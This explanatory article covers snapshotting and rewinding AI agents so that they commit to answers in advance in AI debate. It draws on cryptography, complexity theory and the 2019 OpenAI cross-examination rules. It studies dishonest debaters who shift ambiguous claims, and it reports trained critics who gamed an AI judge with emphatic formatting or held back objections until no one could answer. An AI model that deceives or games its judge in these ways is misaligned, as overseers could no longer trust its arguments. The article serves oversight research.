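# Making AI agents commit to strategies in advance through snapshotting and rewinding

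## Debate, interactive proofs and answers that shift

Snapshotting and rewinding is a technique for overseeing AI agents. An overseer saves a copy of an agent, typically just after it has made a claim, and later runs the agent again from that copy with a new question. The copy has no information about what happened after the save, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit the later conversation. Researchers at OpenAI worked out a version of the technique in 2019 for AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Much of the theory behind the technique is older and comes from cryptography and from complexity theory, the study of what computers can solve and check with limited resources.

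### Work that is hard to judge

Developers train AI systems largely by scoring their outputs. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how much a human can contribute to that score. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when these are done well. In a third group of tasks, a person can read the answer and its explanation and still not know whether the answer is right, because the flaw is too subtle to find without help.

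*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that receives a research question in quantitative social science and returns a finished paper with its code. The agent has made many choices that its instructions never mentioned. It may have calculated hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then written up the most surprising one, which makes chance look like a finding. Even an expert would have trouble judging the whole output directly. Scoring such work by its appearance rewards lazy and incorrect answers. *Writeup*, the account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of the 2019 work at OpenAI, illustrates this with a hired physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson.

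### How debate tries to help

Debate uses a second expert to find flaws in the first expert's argument. In Irving and colleagues' version, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge is normally a human, but can be a weaker AI model or, in theoretical work, an algorithm. The game is zero-sum, so whatever improves one debater's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount, and developers can train both sides by having a model play against itself.

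Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. As a first test, they had agents argue about a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw only six pixels, chosen by the agents. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

A debate can stay short even when the full argument is enormous, because the debaters follow only one line of it. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, which is too many for the judge to count. Alice must split her total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one, and Alice splits that half again. After about forty rounds they disagree about a single number, and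 the judge settles the debate by testing whether it is prime.

Evidence from trained models is growing but mixed. In 2026 Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that debate kept a model from learning to exploit a weaker AI judge's errors on mathematics problems, as long as they capped the length of the critic's statements. The same year Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, saw gains in three of five debater-judge pairings. Also in 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

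The prime-counting debate works partly because numbers are unambiguous, so Alice can't reinterpret her figure for the lower half once she has given it. Ordinary language is less precise, so when Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles, the dishonest side could make an ambiguous statement and later claim to have meant whatever best defended the point under attack. The researchers addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of the opponent saved earlier in the debate.

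### A word that nobody chose

The same difficulty appears in Hangman, a children's game in which a host thinks of a word and a guesser tries to find it letter by letter, with a limited number of misses. In a small version, both players know that the word is *bat*, *cat*, *hat*, *mat*, *rat* or *sat*, and the third miss ends the game. If the host has picked a word at random, a guesser who tries B, C and H wins half the time.

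Now suppose the host hasn't picked a word. The guesser asks for B and the host says no, which is safe because five words still fit. The host says no to C and H for the same reason, then announces that the word was *rat*. Every answer is true of *rat*. Nobody could tell from the record of the game that the host didn't have *rat* in mind all along, yet the guesser's chance of winning has fallen from one half to zero. Programmers call this version Evil Hangman. *The Computational Complexity of Evil Hangman* (2020) formalises it by tracking the set of words that still fit the board. The host can switch between words in that set as long as more than one remains.

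A *strategy* is a rule that gives an agent's response, or its probabilities of responses, to every possible history. The honest host's strategy is to choose a word and answer according to it. The cheating host also has a definite strategy, which is to say no whenever at least one word would still fit afterwards. Only the cheating host uses *adaptive answering*, which means choosing each answer based on what has been asked and said since the original claim, here the claim to have thought of a word.

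The guesser can do little about this if the host is human, but if the host is a program, the guesser can copy it. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of everything that determines how an agent will respond from a given moment on, and *rewinding* means running the agent again from a snapshot with a different question or continuation. The guesser takes a snapshot as soon as the host says it has thought of a word, starts six copies from it, and asks each copy about one letter without revealing what the others were asked.

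| Letter asked of a fresh copy | B | C | H | M | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host that chose *rat* | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Host that chose nothing | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Each answer in the bottom row is reasonable on its own, since it would leave five words, but together the answers rule out the whole list. If the guesser had asked one host the same six questions in a single conversation, with no limit on misses, the host would have said no five times and yes to the last letter, and the answers would have been consistent.

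A more careful cheating host might say yes to R when R is the first question and otherwise carry on as before. Fresh copies would then look honest. But if the guesser tries B, C and R in the live game, answering no to R contradicts the copy that was asked R first, and answering yes reveals the word. The guesser therefore has to compare the copies with the live game as well as with one another. A host that passes both comparisons on these questions is answering as if it had chosen *rat* at the start.

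If copies of the host give contradictory answers, this shows that it had not settled on a word, but not that it meant to cheat. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on four open-weight language models in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. A scripted player guessed letters for four turns, then the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the board and included the revealed word. A run counted as consistent if the model confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other four.

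Models that could see only the public conversation passed in 2% to 12% of runs. When the same models could keep their private reasoning from turn to turn, they passed in 82% to 98%. The failures occurred because standard chat interfaces discard a model's private reasoning after each turn, so even a model that had picked a word would no longer have it when the next guess arrived. When offered a plausible word, some models tended to confirm it, while others rejected every word.

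### Provers, verifiers and oracles

Complexity theorists study a cleaner version of this situation, called an interactive proof. A powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* with limited time that a claim is true. In debate, the debaters are provers and the judge is the verifier. A useful protocol needs two properties. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when it is argued honestly. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever a dishonest prover tries. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, uses a definition in which the chance of either kind of error is below 2<sup>−n</sup> for a claim *n* symbols long, which is less than one in a million for a claim of twenty symbols.

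Li and colleagues apply both properties to debate. Alice can win by arguing honestly if the original claim is correct, whatever Bob does. If the claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol, whatever Alice does.

Soundness comes from Bob's random checks, as in this example of theirs with round numbers filled in. Alice and Bob agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 300 published papers on the subject support it. Alice marks 200 papers as supporting. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most 150 papers support it, so at least 50 of her marks are false. Bob picks a marked paper at random and has at least a one in four chance of hitting a false mark. After sixteen independent picks, the chance that he has found none is at most about 1%.

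*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions a language model and sometimes makes a mistake when checking a claim. Each extra check guards against false claims but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If the person examining Bob's papers gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single failed check is enough for rejection, an honest Alice passes all sixteen checks only about 85% of the time.

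These calculations depend on Alice marking her papers before Bob picks. Suppose she only announces that 200 papers support the assumption, and Bob has to ask about papers one at a time. Whenever he names one that does not support it, she replies that it was never among her 200. She can exclude up to 100 papers this way and Bob asks about only sixteen, so his chance of catching her drops to zero.

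Bob would like to question an *oracle*, a fixed table of answers settled before any question is asked. A prover, by contrast, can let its answer to the tenth question depend on the previous nine. Babai and colleagues call this a "seemingly slight difference" and show that it matters a great deal. Theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them or to check an answer, and the result involves three of these classes. A resource is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, and exponential if it can grow like two raised to such a power.

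- **NP** contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a verifier can read and check in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can settle, and whose answers it can therefore check, with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.
- **NEXP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check in full.

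A verifier that reads a single written proof can check only claims in NP. If it can question one adaptive prover, it can check any claim in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues showed that judging a debate between perfect players also allows it to check any claim in PSPACE. If the prover is replaced with an oracle, which is a fixed table of answers, the verifier can check any claim in NEXP. Each of these classes contains the one before it. The oracle's table is exponentially long, so the verifier could never read all of it, but it can look up a few entries at random. These look-ups count as evidence because the rest of the table cannot change in response.

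A verifier cannot assume that a prover's answers were fixed in advance, like entries in a table, so theorists looked for ways to make provers behave as if they were. Babai and colleagues describe a method that uses two provers who cannot communicate. The verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then puts one of them, chosen at random, to the other, who has not heard the rest. Provers who shift their answers risk contradicting each other, and enough repetitions make it nearly certain that the verifier will catch them. Questioning earlier copies of a debater serves the same purpose, and Barnes and colleagues report that in theory it expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. Irving and colleagues warn that such results are analogies, since the proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which no trained model has.

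Cryptographers face the same problem, because a party to a protocol can often gain by changing a value after seeing what the others do. They address it with commitment schemes, which fix a hidden value before the questions come, and with rewinding, in which an algorithm runs a prover several times from one saved state and compares the answers.

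## How questioning an earlier copy works in debate

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving tested debate at OpenAI with people in every role. The debaters understood a physics puzzle that the judge did not. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, while the other defended a wrong answer by whatever means worked. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. A typical puzzle is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

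Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They chose this high threshold because they wanted rules that give honesty a systematic advantage, which a slight statistical edge would not have shown. Their early debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

In those debates, the two sides took turns writing freely, so the dishonest side could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with a new one. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest side asked what "the density varying" meant and added an unrelated question, which delayed an answer and shifted attention.

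The team responded by requiring each debater to break an argument into short claims and limiting each new round to a single dispute from the round before. This made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but it also made ambiguous wording more useful to them, because a judge who sees only one small piece of an argument lacks the context that would show what its words mean.

### A claim with two meanings

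Suppose Alice wants to prove a false conclusion, Y. She claims that X is true and that X implies Y, and she words X ambiguously. One reading is true but does not imply Y, while the other implies Y but is false. If Bob attacks X, Alice says she meant the true reading. If he attacks the step from X to Y, she says she meant the reading that implies Y. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack.

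The team encountered this problem in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside. The water level doesn't change, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. More ice ends up below the waterline, but the air no longer takes up room there.

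| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | True | Does not follow |
| The ice and the air inside it | False | Would follow |

Each reading makes one step of the argument fail. A debater who can switch between them from round to round can defend either step.

If a phrase had only two meanings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent intended, but phrases often have more. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the space the ice takes up below the waterline, or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity, or the net downward force, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. A debater with 250 characters cannot resolve every ambiguity, and the opponent can exploit any that remain. The honest debater can try to explain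 to the judge that the opponent used the phrase differently in another round, but the team found that this did not work reliably. The judge cannot simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters also write ambiguous sentences.

Barnes first looked for a way to make debaters commit to their claims in advance. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for his podcast AXRP, she said she had considered requiring debaters to write down every claim they might need and then argue only by referring to that list. The list would have been impossibly long, because an opponent can take an argument in many directions. She discussed the problem with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and suggested asking a version of the debater that does not know what happened next. A saved copy of the debater makes the list unnecessary, because it can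 supply any entry on request.

### The rules

Under the 2019 rules, both debaters start a round by writing an argument at the same time, with two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. A debater who receives an objection can concede it, which adds it to the argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose which one, so that the rules would have to work under unfavourable conditions. The debate ends when no challenged objection remains or after a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides the last round, and its winner wins the debate.

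A debater can cross-examine instead of making an argument:

- The debater picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
- The question goes to a copy of whoever wrote that text, taken directly after they wrote it. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
- The debater can ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The judge sees that question and answer, and who gave it.

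The timing of the copy matters because a debater who has just written a claim does not yet know which part of the argument the other side will attack. Barnes and Christiano made this explicit in *Debate update* when they revised the rules in December 2020. Because answers also count as text, a debater can follow up a vague answer by questioning the copy that gave it.

The questioner has an advantage because they can choose which of the ten answers to quote. If a debater changes the story in only a few answers, the questioner can quote one of those to show the contradiction. An honest debater has to be consistent in all ten, because a dishonest questioner could quote an accidental slip.

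Cross-examination defines the meaning of every statement in the debate as whatever the debater who wrote it would have said it meant if asked immediately afterward. This definition also covers questions the debaters write, but not the question that starts the debate, because neither debater wrote it. The team acknowledged this gap in a comment on its write-up. In later experiments, a person called the question-definer, who did not see the debate, filled the gap by explaining what the original question meant.

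The judge assumes that at least one debater never lies or misleads. The judge can therefore treat a claim as true if both debaters accept it, and should rule against a debater who has clearly contradicted themselves. Applying these rules is easier than weighing two long arguments about unfamiliar physics.

### A worked example with prime numbers

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a dispute about the number of primes up to 20. The correct number is eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Alice, who is dishonest, says nine. There are four primes between 10 and 20, so she has to claim five up to 10, where there are only four. Bob objects to that claim, and it becomes the topic of the next round.

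Alice now has to support her answer of five. She says that there are three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two primes "between 5 and 10". The second count is correct if "between" includes 5, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but otherwise 7 is the only one.

Without cross-examination, Bob has to guess whether Alice's range from 5 to 10 includes 5. If he objects that it contains only one prime, she replies that she was including 5. If he objects that her two ranges both count 5, she replies that the second obviously starts after 5.

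Bob instead questions a copy of Alice before he objects. He asks it to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Bob now objects to the count of two, and can quote the definition if Alice tries to change it. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10 and finds one prime, so Bob wins.

Alice would also have lost if the copy had included 5 in the range. The count of two would have been correct, but Bob would have objected that three and two do not add up to five different primes. Bob can wait for her answer before deciding what to attack, so she has to answer without knowing what he will choose.

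### Commit or contradict

The general argument for cross-examination is that it helps the opponent expose a dishonest debater whether or not the debater's copies answer consistently. If they do, the debater has in effect committed to one version of the argument, and the opponent can attack the step that fails in it. If they don't, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks earlier copies of the other debater whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. If the copies usually say the ice alone, the honest side attacks the conclusion, because more ice below the waterline does not mean that more water has moved. If they usually say the ice and the air, it attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes rather than sinking. If the answers vary, it can quote two that conflict.

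Some ambiguities take more than one question to resolve. The questioner can then ask different copies about different details and, as in Hangman, the answers will fit together only if the debater had a coherent argument to begin with. Barnes and colleagues called their case for this in ordinary language "hand-wavy". In the formal setting, the same idea expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. A consistent argument can still be wrong, and Barnes and Christiano later found that a dishonest debater could often build one so large that neither side knew where the error was.

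The argument also assumes that copies give definite answers. A copy might instead say that the question is badly framed, or that neither reading is quite right. Barnes and colleagues reply that a debater needs specific claims to make a case. If a copy will not say whether a claim is true, the debater can no longer rely on it, because the opponent can show the refusal to the judge. The honest side can also rephrase the question to address the copy's objection, and quote the answer if the copy still avoids the point.

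This reply works best when the judge can recognise evasion. Honest experts also have to reject some questions, so a judge who knows little physics may not be able to tell a fair correction from an excuse. The 200-character limit gives a debater one more reason to be vague.

The snapshot makes evasion less useful. In a live exchange, a debater can choose to be vague only when a precise answer would hurt its case. An earlier copy has no information about whether precision will help or hurt, so a policy of vague answers also loses the precise answers that would have helped. Barnes and colleagues still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rules.

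### Versions for human players

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team designed two substitutes, the simpler of which is backtracking. If Alice answers a question about an earlier statement in a way Bob did not expect, the players return to the round in which she made the statement. Alice confirms how she will answer, and they replay the debate from there, with Bob free to make different moves. Once a debate finishes without backtracking, Bob must have correctly predicted every answer he wanted to use, so the effect is the same as if Alice had committed to those answers at the start.

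A debater who expects to lose could keep backtracking to prevent the debate from ending, so this version depends on good faith. The players also have to tell each other how they understand their own terms, because otherwise honest misunderstandings would make them backtrack repeatedly.

The other version uses teams of two. Alice and Bob each have a partner, and both partners leave the room. During the debate, Alice and Bob can write notes on what they mean, which the judge does not see. If Bob suspects that Alice has adapted an answer to suit the later debate, he can challenge it:

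1. Alice's partner reads the debate and notes up to the statement in question, and answers the same question.
2. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, without knowing who wrote which.
3. If Bob's partner correctly identifies the answer from Alice's partner, Bob's team wins.

If Alice is answering honestly, the two answers should look alike, and Bob's partner can only guess which is which. If she has adapted her answer, it should differ in a way that helps her in the current round, which Bob's partner can look for. The team had not tested this version when it published the rules, and readers soon pointed out problems with it in the comments.

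One reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of persuading the judge should issue a challenge, even if it suspects nothing. A penalty for a wrong guess would not remove this incentive if the team is going to lose anyway. The rules would need to make an unfounded challenge almost certain to fail.

The same reader noticed that a challenge leaks context, because Bob's partner reads the whole debate while Alice's partner sees only part of it. If Bob has reached a point where two conflicting answers are possible, he could issue a challenge just to let his partner see which one he now needs. And if the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team might use it early to keep the honest team from using it.

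Another suggestion was to ask Alice and her partner the same yes-or-no question and give Bob the win if their answers differ. But Bob could then ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Alice and her partner could also agree to always say yes. Randomly reversing the question would help against that, as long as the players could not tell whether it was reversed.

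Yes-or-no questions also miss some forms of cheating. A commenter described a word-guessing game like Hangman, in which Alice has no word but leaves a note telling her partner to pretend she has one. Both would answer yes to "do you have a word?" If Bob asks for the word itself, the partner has to invent one, and it will probably not match the word Alice gives.

Another objection was that Alice's partner might predict how the debate would go and give the answer Alice would later need. A copy of an AI system could do the same. This matters most when the question comes after the attack, as in a challenge. In the prime-number debate, Bob asked his question before choosing his attack, so even a copy that predicted his behaviour perfectly would have known only that he would attack whichever step its answer made false. The commenter likewise preferred to question Alice directly, as soon as she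 seemed to be hiding behind an ambiguity, even if Bob then had to switch to another line of argument.

The December 2020 rules dropped the guessing stage. Instead, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers each cross-examination question. This removes the incentive to guess blindly and rewards debaters for writing clear notes. However, the teammate can still predict the later debate, and a question can still be so obscure that two honest people would answer it differently.

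### Copies that know each other's plans

The case for cross-examination also relies on the assumption that the two debaters are copies of the same model and each knows what the other knows. The honest debater can then predict the dishonest one's answers, or how often it will give each answer, and tell which question will expose the problem.

A reader disputed this, arguing that if two copies of a person raced to solve different puzzles, each would work on their own puzzle and not know what the other had worked out. Debaters might likewise spend their effort on their own arguments. A respondent suggested that the debaters share activations (the intermediate results a model computes while working on a particular input) as well as weights (the fixed numbers it learns in training). In practice, one model would do the thinking and be consulted twice, once for each side. The respondent was uncertain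 about this detail, but less so than about whether the general approach would work at all.

The assumption matters more for some arguments than for others. In the prime-number debate, Bob could question Alice to find out what she meant. He needs to predict her answers only when an argument is too large to question piece by piece.

Shared knowledge also complicates training. A dishonest debater does best if all its copies give an ambiguous phrase the same meaning, so that they don't contradict one another, and the opponent doesn't know which meaning it is. Since the opponent is a copy too, the debater has to be unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with the others. Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no side could do better by changing only its own.

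Researchers have compared the problem to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, teammates lose if they play different moves, and neither team can agree on a move in secret. A team that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors. In the ordinary game, players escape this cycle by choosing at random. Here, teammates who choose at random match only one time in three, so a team can always do better by settling on a single move, which another move then beats.

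If each of the four players could change strategy only on their own, random play would be stable, because no player could gain by switching. But copies of a debater share their weights, so training changes them together, and the team worried that this would produce strange or unstable behaviour. Giving the copies a shared secret would remove the instability, but it could weaken cross-examination, which is hard on a dishonest debater because its copies can't coordinate in secret.

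Agents can learn bad strategies even in a game that has a good equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on prover–estimator debate, in which one agent breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. This game does not involve snapshots, but the result suggests that proving cross-examination has a good equilibrium would not be enough to show that agents will learn it.

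The judge's assumption that one debater is perfectly honest could also cause problems early in training, when both debaters may be partly dishonest. A judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them little reason to become somewhat more honest. One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that the more dishonest debater will on average be the first to tell a lie that the other can expose.

### What researchers have tested

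The evidence from 2019 is informal. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but gave no comparison of judges' accuracy with and without it. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited people with a good grasp of physics and a talent for deception to play the dishonest side. They would face trained honest debaters, and judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. If the rules held up, the team planned to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

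The December update describes the problems that human debates had exposed and the rule that addressed each one. It lists cross-examination as the solution to ambiguity, but reports no win rates. The following year Barnes, who had by then stopped working on debate, told Filan that the team thought it had fixed ambiguity by changing the rules, and that cross-examination was the rule she was most pleased with.

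Later experiments mostly used language models as debaters, and those described below did not let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent. In some, debaters had no chance to change their story. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates with no imposed structure, in which each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Earlier attempts at multi-round debates had failed because the models did not engage with their opponents. The debaters could read a long passage that the judge could not. As the judge trained alongside the debaters, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with about 67% for a judge that saw no arguments.

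*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used two-turn debates in which both debaters wrote simultaneously. Judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. The researchers found no such benefit from training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, a set-up known as consultancy. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), earlier studies of one-turn and two-turn debates between people, on similar reading questions, found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy.

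Some studies allowed questions, but the questions went to debaters who had followed the whole debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) includes an "interactive" version in which the judge can make a statement after each round. Debate beat consultancy in that study. Elasky and colleagues tried judge questions in preliminary runs with one model, found no significant effect on accuracy, and left them out of their main experiments. These results are weak evidence about snapshots, because in both cases the debaters could adapt their replies to everything said so far.

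Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening statement, and found no change in the judge's performance. Their tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers can be checked by running tests on the program or comparing the grid with the correct one. Debaters gain little by reinterpreting their words in such tasks, so cross-examination would have little to correct. A fairer test would use questions whose terms are hard to define, such as the iceberg puzzle, and compare answers from saved copies with answers from the live debater.

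In 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic adapted in a different way. Alice proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, and Bob read and criticised it. Training with debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training against an AI judge alone and training with the correct answers. But Bob also learned to use bold type and capital letters and to insist that the judge must reject the solution because of a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs without the cap on the length of his statements, accuracy collapsed. Questioning an earlier copy would not prevent a critic from using these tactics.

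Cross-examination might help against a tactic that critics learned in another project, by Lennie Wells and a colleague at MATS, a research training programme. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, describes how these critics held back their best objection until the final turn, when nobody could answer it. With cross-examination, the proposer could ask a copy of the critic, taken after its first turn, to state its most serious objection. If the copy named the objection, the proposer could respond in time. If the copy said it had none, the proposer could quote that answer against the critic's last statement.

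The post proposes cross-examination as used in American school and college debating, where each speaker faces three minutes of questions after an opening speech. This lacks the main feature of a snapshot, because the speaker remembers everything that has happened. The post reports no experiment. In the comments, Ethan Elasky recommended another rule, from December 2020, under which a debater can give up a small part of its score for a further round. A proposer facing a misleading last-minute objection could then use the extra round to answer it. The post's author had not known about the work at OpenAI, and added links to it a day after publishing.

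## What a snapshot guarantees and what it does not

To check Alice's 200 papers, Bob needed a table of answers that she could not change while he was questioning her. Under ideal conditions, a snapshot of Alice gives him one.

### A table that nobody writes down

Suppose an agent is deterministic, so the same saved state and input always produce the same output. An overseer takes a snapshot, starts a fresh copy for each question and gives each copy only that question. Every copy starts from the same state, so its answer depends only on the question. The order of the questions makes no difference, because no copy learns what the others were asked.

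From the moment of the snapshot, the agent behaves as an oracle, with a fixed answer to each question. The 2019 debate rules allow questions of 200 characters. Using only letters and spaces, that makes more than 10<sup>286</sup> possible questions, too many to list in a table, but the overseer can look up the answer to any of them by running a copy of the agent from the snapshot.

The guarantee fails if the snapshot omits something that affects the agent's answers, if the agent's replies are partly random, or if information passes between copies. Even when the guarantee holds, it means only that the answers are fixed, and they may all be false.

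### Why separated provers amount to a table

The link between separate copies and tables comes from Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*. They proved that a verifier that consults an oracle can check exactly the same claims as one that questions several provers who cannot communicate.

One half of the proof shows that a table of replies can replace the provers. A prover's reply depends on the claim, which prover it is and the messages it has received so far. The table has an entry for every such combination, so a verifier can replay the whole interrogation by looking up replies. If the claim is true, the honest provers' replies make a convincing table. No table for a false claim can be more convincing than the provers could be, because they could have read their replies from the same table.

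The other half replaces a table with provers. It starts with a verifier that asks an oracle at most *n*<sup>k</sup> questions about a claim *n* symbols long, where *k* is a fixed number.

1. The verifier puts 4*n*<sup>k+1</sup> provers in a random order.
2. It puts each question to the next *n* provers in that order, and never returns to a prover that has already answered.
3. If the *n* answers are the same, the verifier treats them as the oracle's answer. If they differ, it rejects the claim.

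Honest provers all answer from the same table, so they always agree and do as well as the oracle would. Dishonest provers may each have a different table. To bound what they can achieve, Fortnow and colleagues imagine one more table, containing the answer most of the provers would give to each question. This majority table is an oracle like any other, so it fools the verifier with probability below 2<sup>−n</sup>.

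The provers can do better only if all *n* provers asked some question give the minority answer. At most half of the original provers, or 2*n*<sup>k+1</sup>, would give it. The verifier uses at most a quarter of the provers, so more than 3*n*<sup>k+1</sup> are available when it picks the next *n*. The chance that all *n* come from the minority is therefore at most (2/3)<sup>n</sup>. Summing this over all the questions and adding the chance that the majority table itself succeeds gives a total below (*n*<sup>k</sup> + 1)(2/3)<sup>n</sup>.

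For a claim of 100 symbols and a verifier that asks 10,000 questions, the method needs four million provers, and a false claim gets through less than once in 40 trillion attempts. Babai and colleagues' proof needs only two provers but many more rounds. It rechecks one random question out of 10,000, which may catch a changed answer only once in 10,000 tries, so it repeats the whole interrogation a million times.

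A verifier questioning separate provers has to test whether they agree, because their tables of answers might differ. Copies of a deterministic agent made from one snapshot share the same table from the start, so the verifier needs only one copy per question, with no extra provers or repetition.

### What a fixed table can prove

A verifier with a table can check only problems in NEXP. Fortnow and colleagues showed this by describing a machine that guesses the entire table and then runs the verifier on every possible sequence of coin tosses, which takes exponential time. Babai and colleagues proved that the verifier can check every problem in NEXP. Their table stores an exponentially long proof as values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind disagree at most points, so an error in the proof spreads across many entries, and a few random look-ups will probably expose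 it.

This construction works only if the verifier has a complete mathematical description of what counts as correct. Fortnow and colleagues proved that the result can fail when the claim depends on a black box, which everyone can consult but nobody can look inside. Human judgement is such a black box. Suppose the claim is that a careful reader would approve each of a billion clauses, but one clause is bad. A verifier that can show the reader only a thousand random clauses will include the bad one about once in a million runs. A table of prepared answers doesn't help, because the table can list every clause as fine.

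An opponent solves this problem by pointing to the bad clause, so the reader has to judge only that one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the theorem that debate can decide everything in PSPACE still holds when a black box is added, but the matching theorem for a single prover does not.

### From PSPACE to NEXP in debate

Barnes and Christiano state that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, but the original proof is in an informal document. The closest published results are older and concern similar games. Babai and colleagues cite work by Simon and by Orponen on a game that captures exactly NEXP, in which one side fixes a table and the other tries every possible challenge to it.

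The same argument applies to debate. Alice claims that an exponentially long proof exists and that a certain machine accepts it. Bob takes a snapshot of her and names one step of the machine's run that he says is wrong. The run may have 2<sup>n</sup> steps, but Bob needs only *n* bits to identify one. The judge asks a fresh copy of Alice for each of the few entries in her table of the run that affect this step, then checks the step. If the table contains an error anywhere, Bob can name it. Without the snapshot, Alice could wait to learn which step was in dispute and then invent entries that made it look right, and nobody would compare them with the rest of the table.

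Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995), in *Alternation in Interaction*, proved a result for two provers who compete, as debaters do. Suppose the judge needs Alice's answers to two questions but cannot ask her both, because she would fit one answer to the other. The judge asks her one, chosen at random, and asks her opponent, Bob, what she would say to each. Bob knows how Alice would answer any question, but not which one she received. If he misreports her answers, the judge catches him at least half the time. Repeating the questions in a suitable way gives a system that can check exactly the claims in NEXP.

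Bob's knowledge of Alice's strategy replaces a second copy of her. This resembles the assumption in AI debate that each debater knows what the other knows. It also matters that her strategy gives a definite answer to each question. In a restricted version of the game, fixed strategies let the judge check everything in NP. When Kiwi and colleagues let the provers choose their strategies at random, Bob knew how likely each of Alice's answers was but not which one she would give, and the judge could check only P, the class of questions a computer can settle unaided in polynomial time.

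### One wrong step in a million

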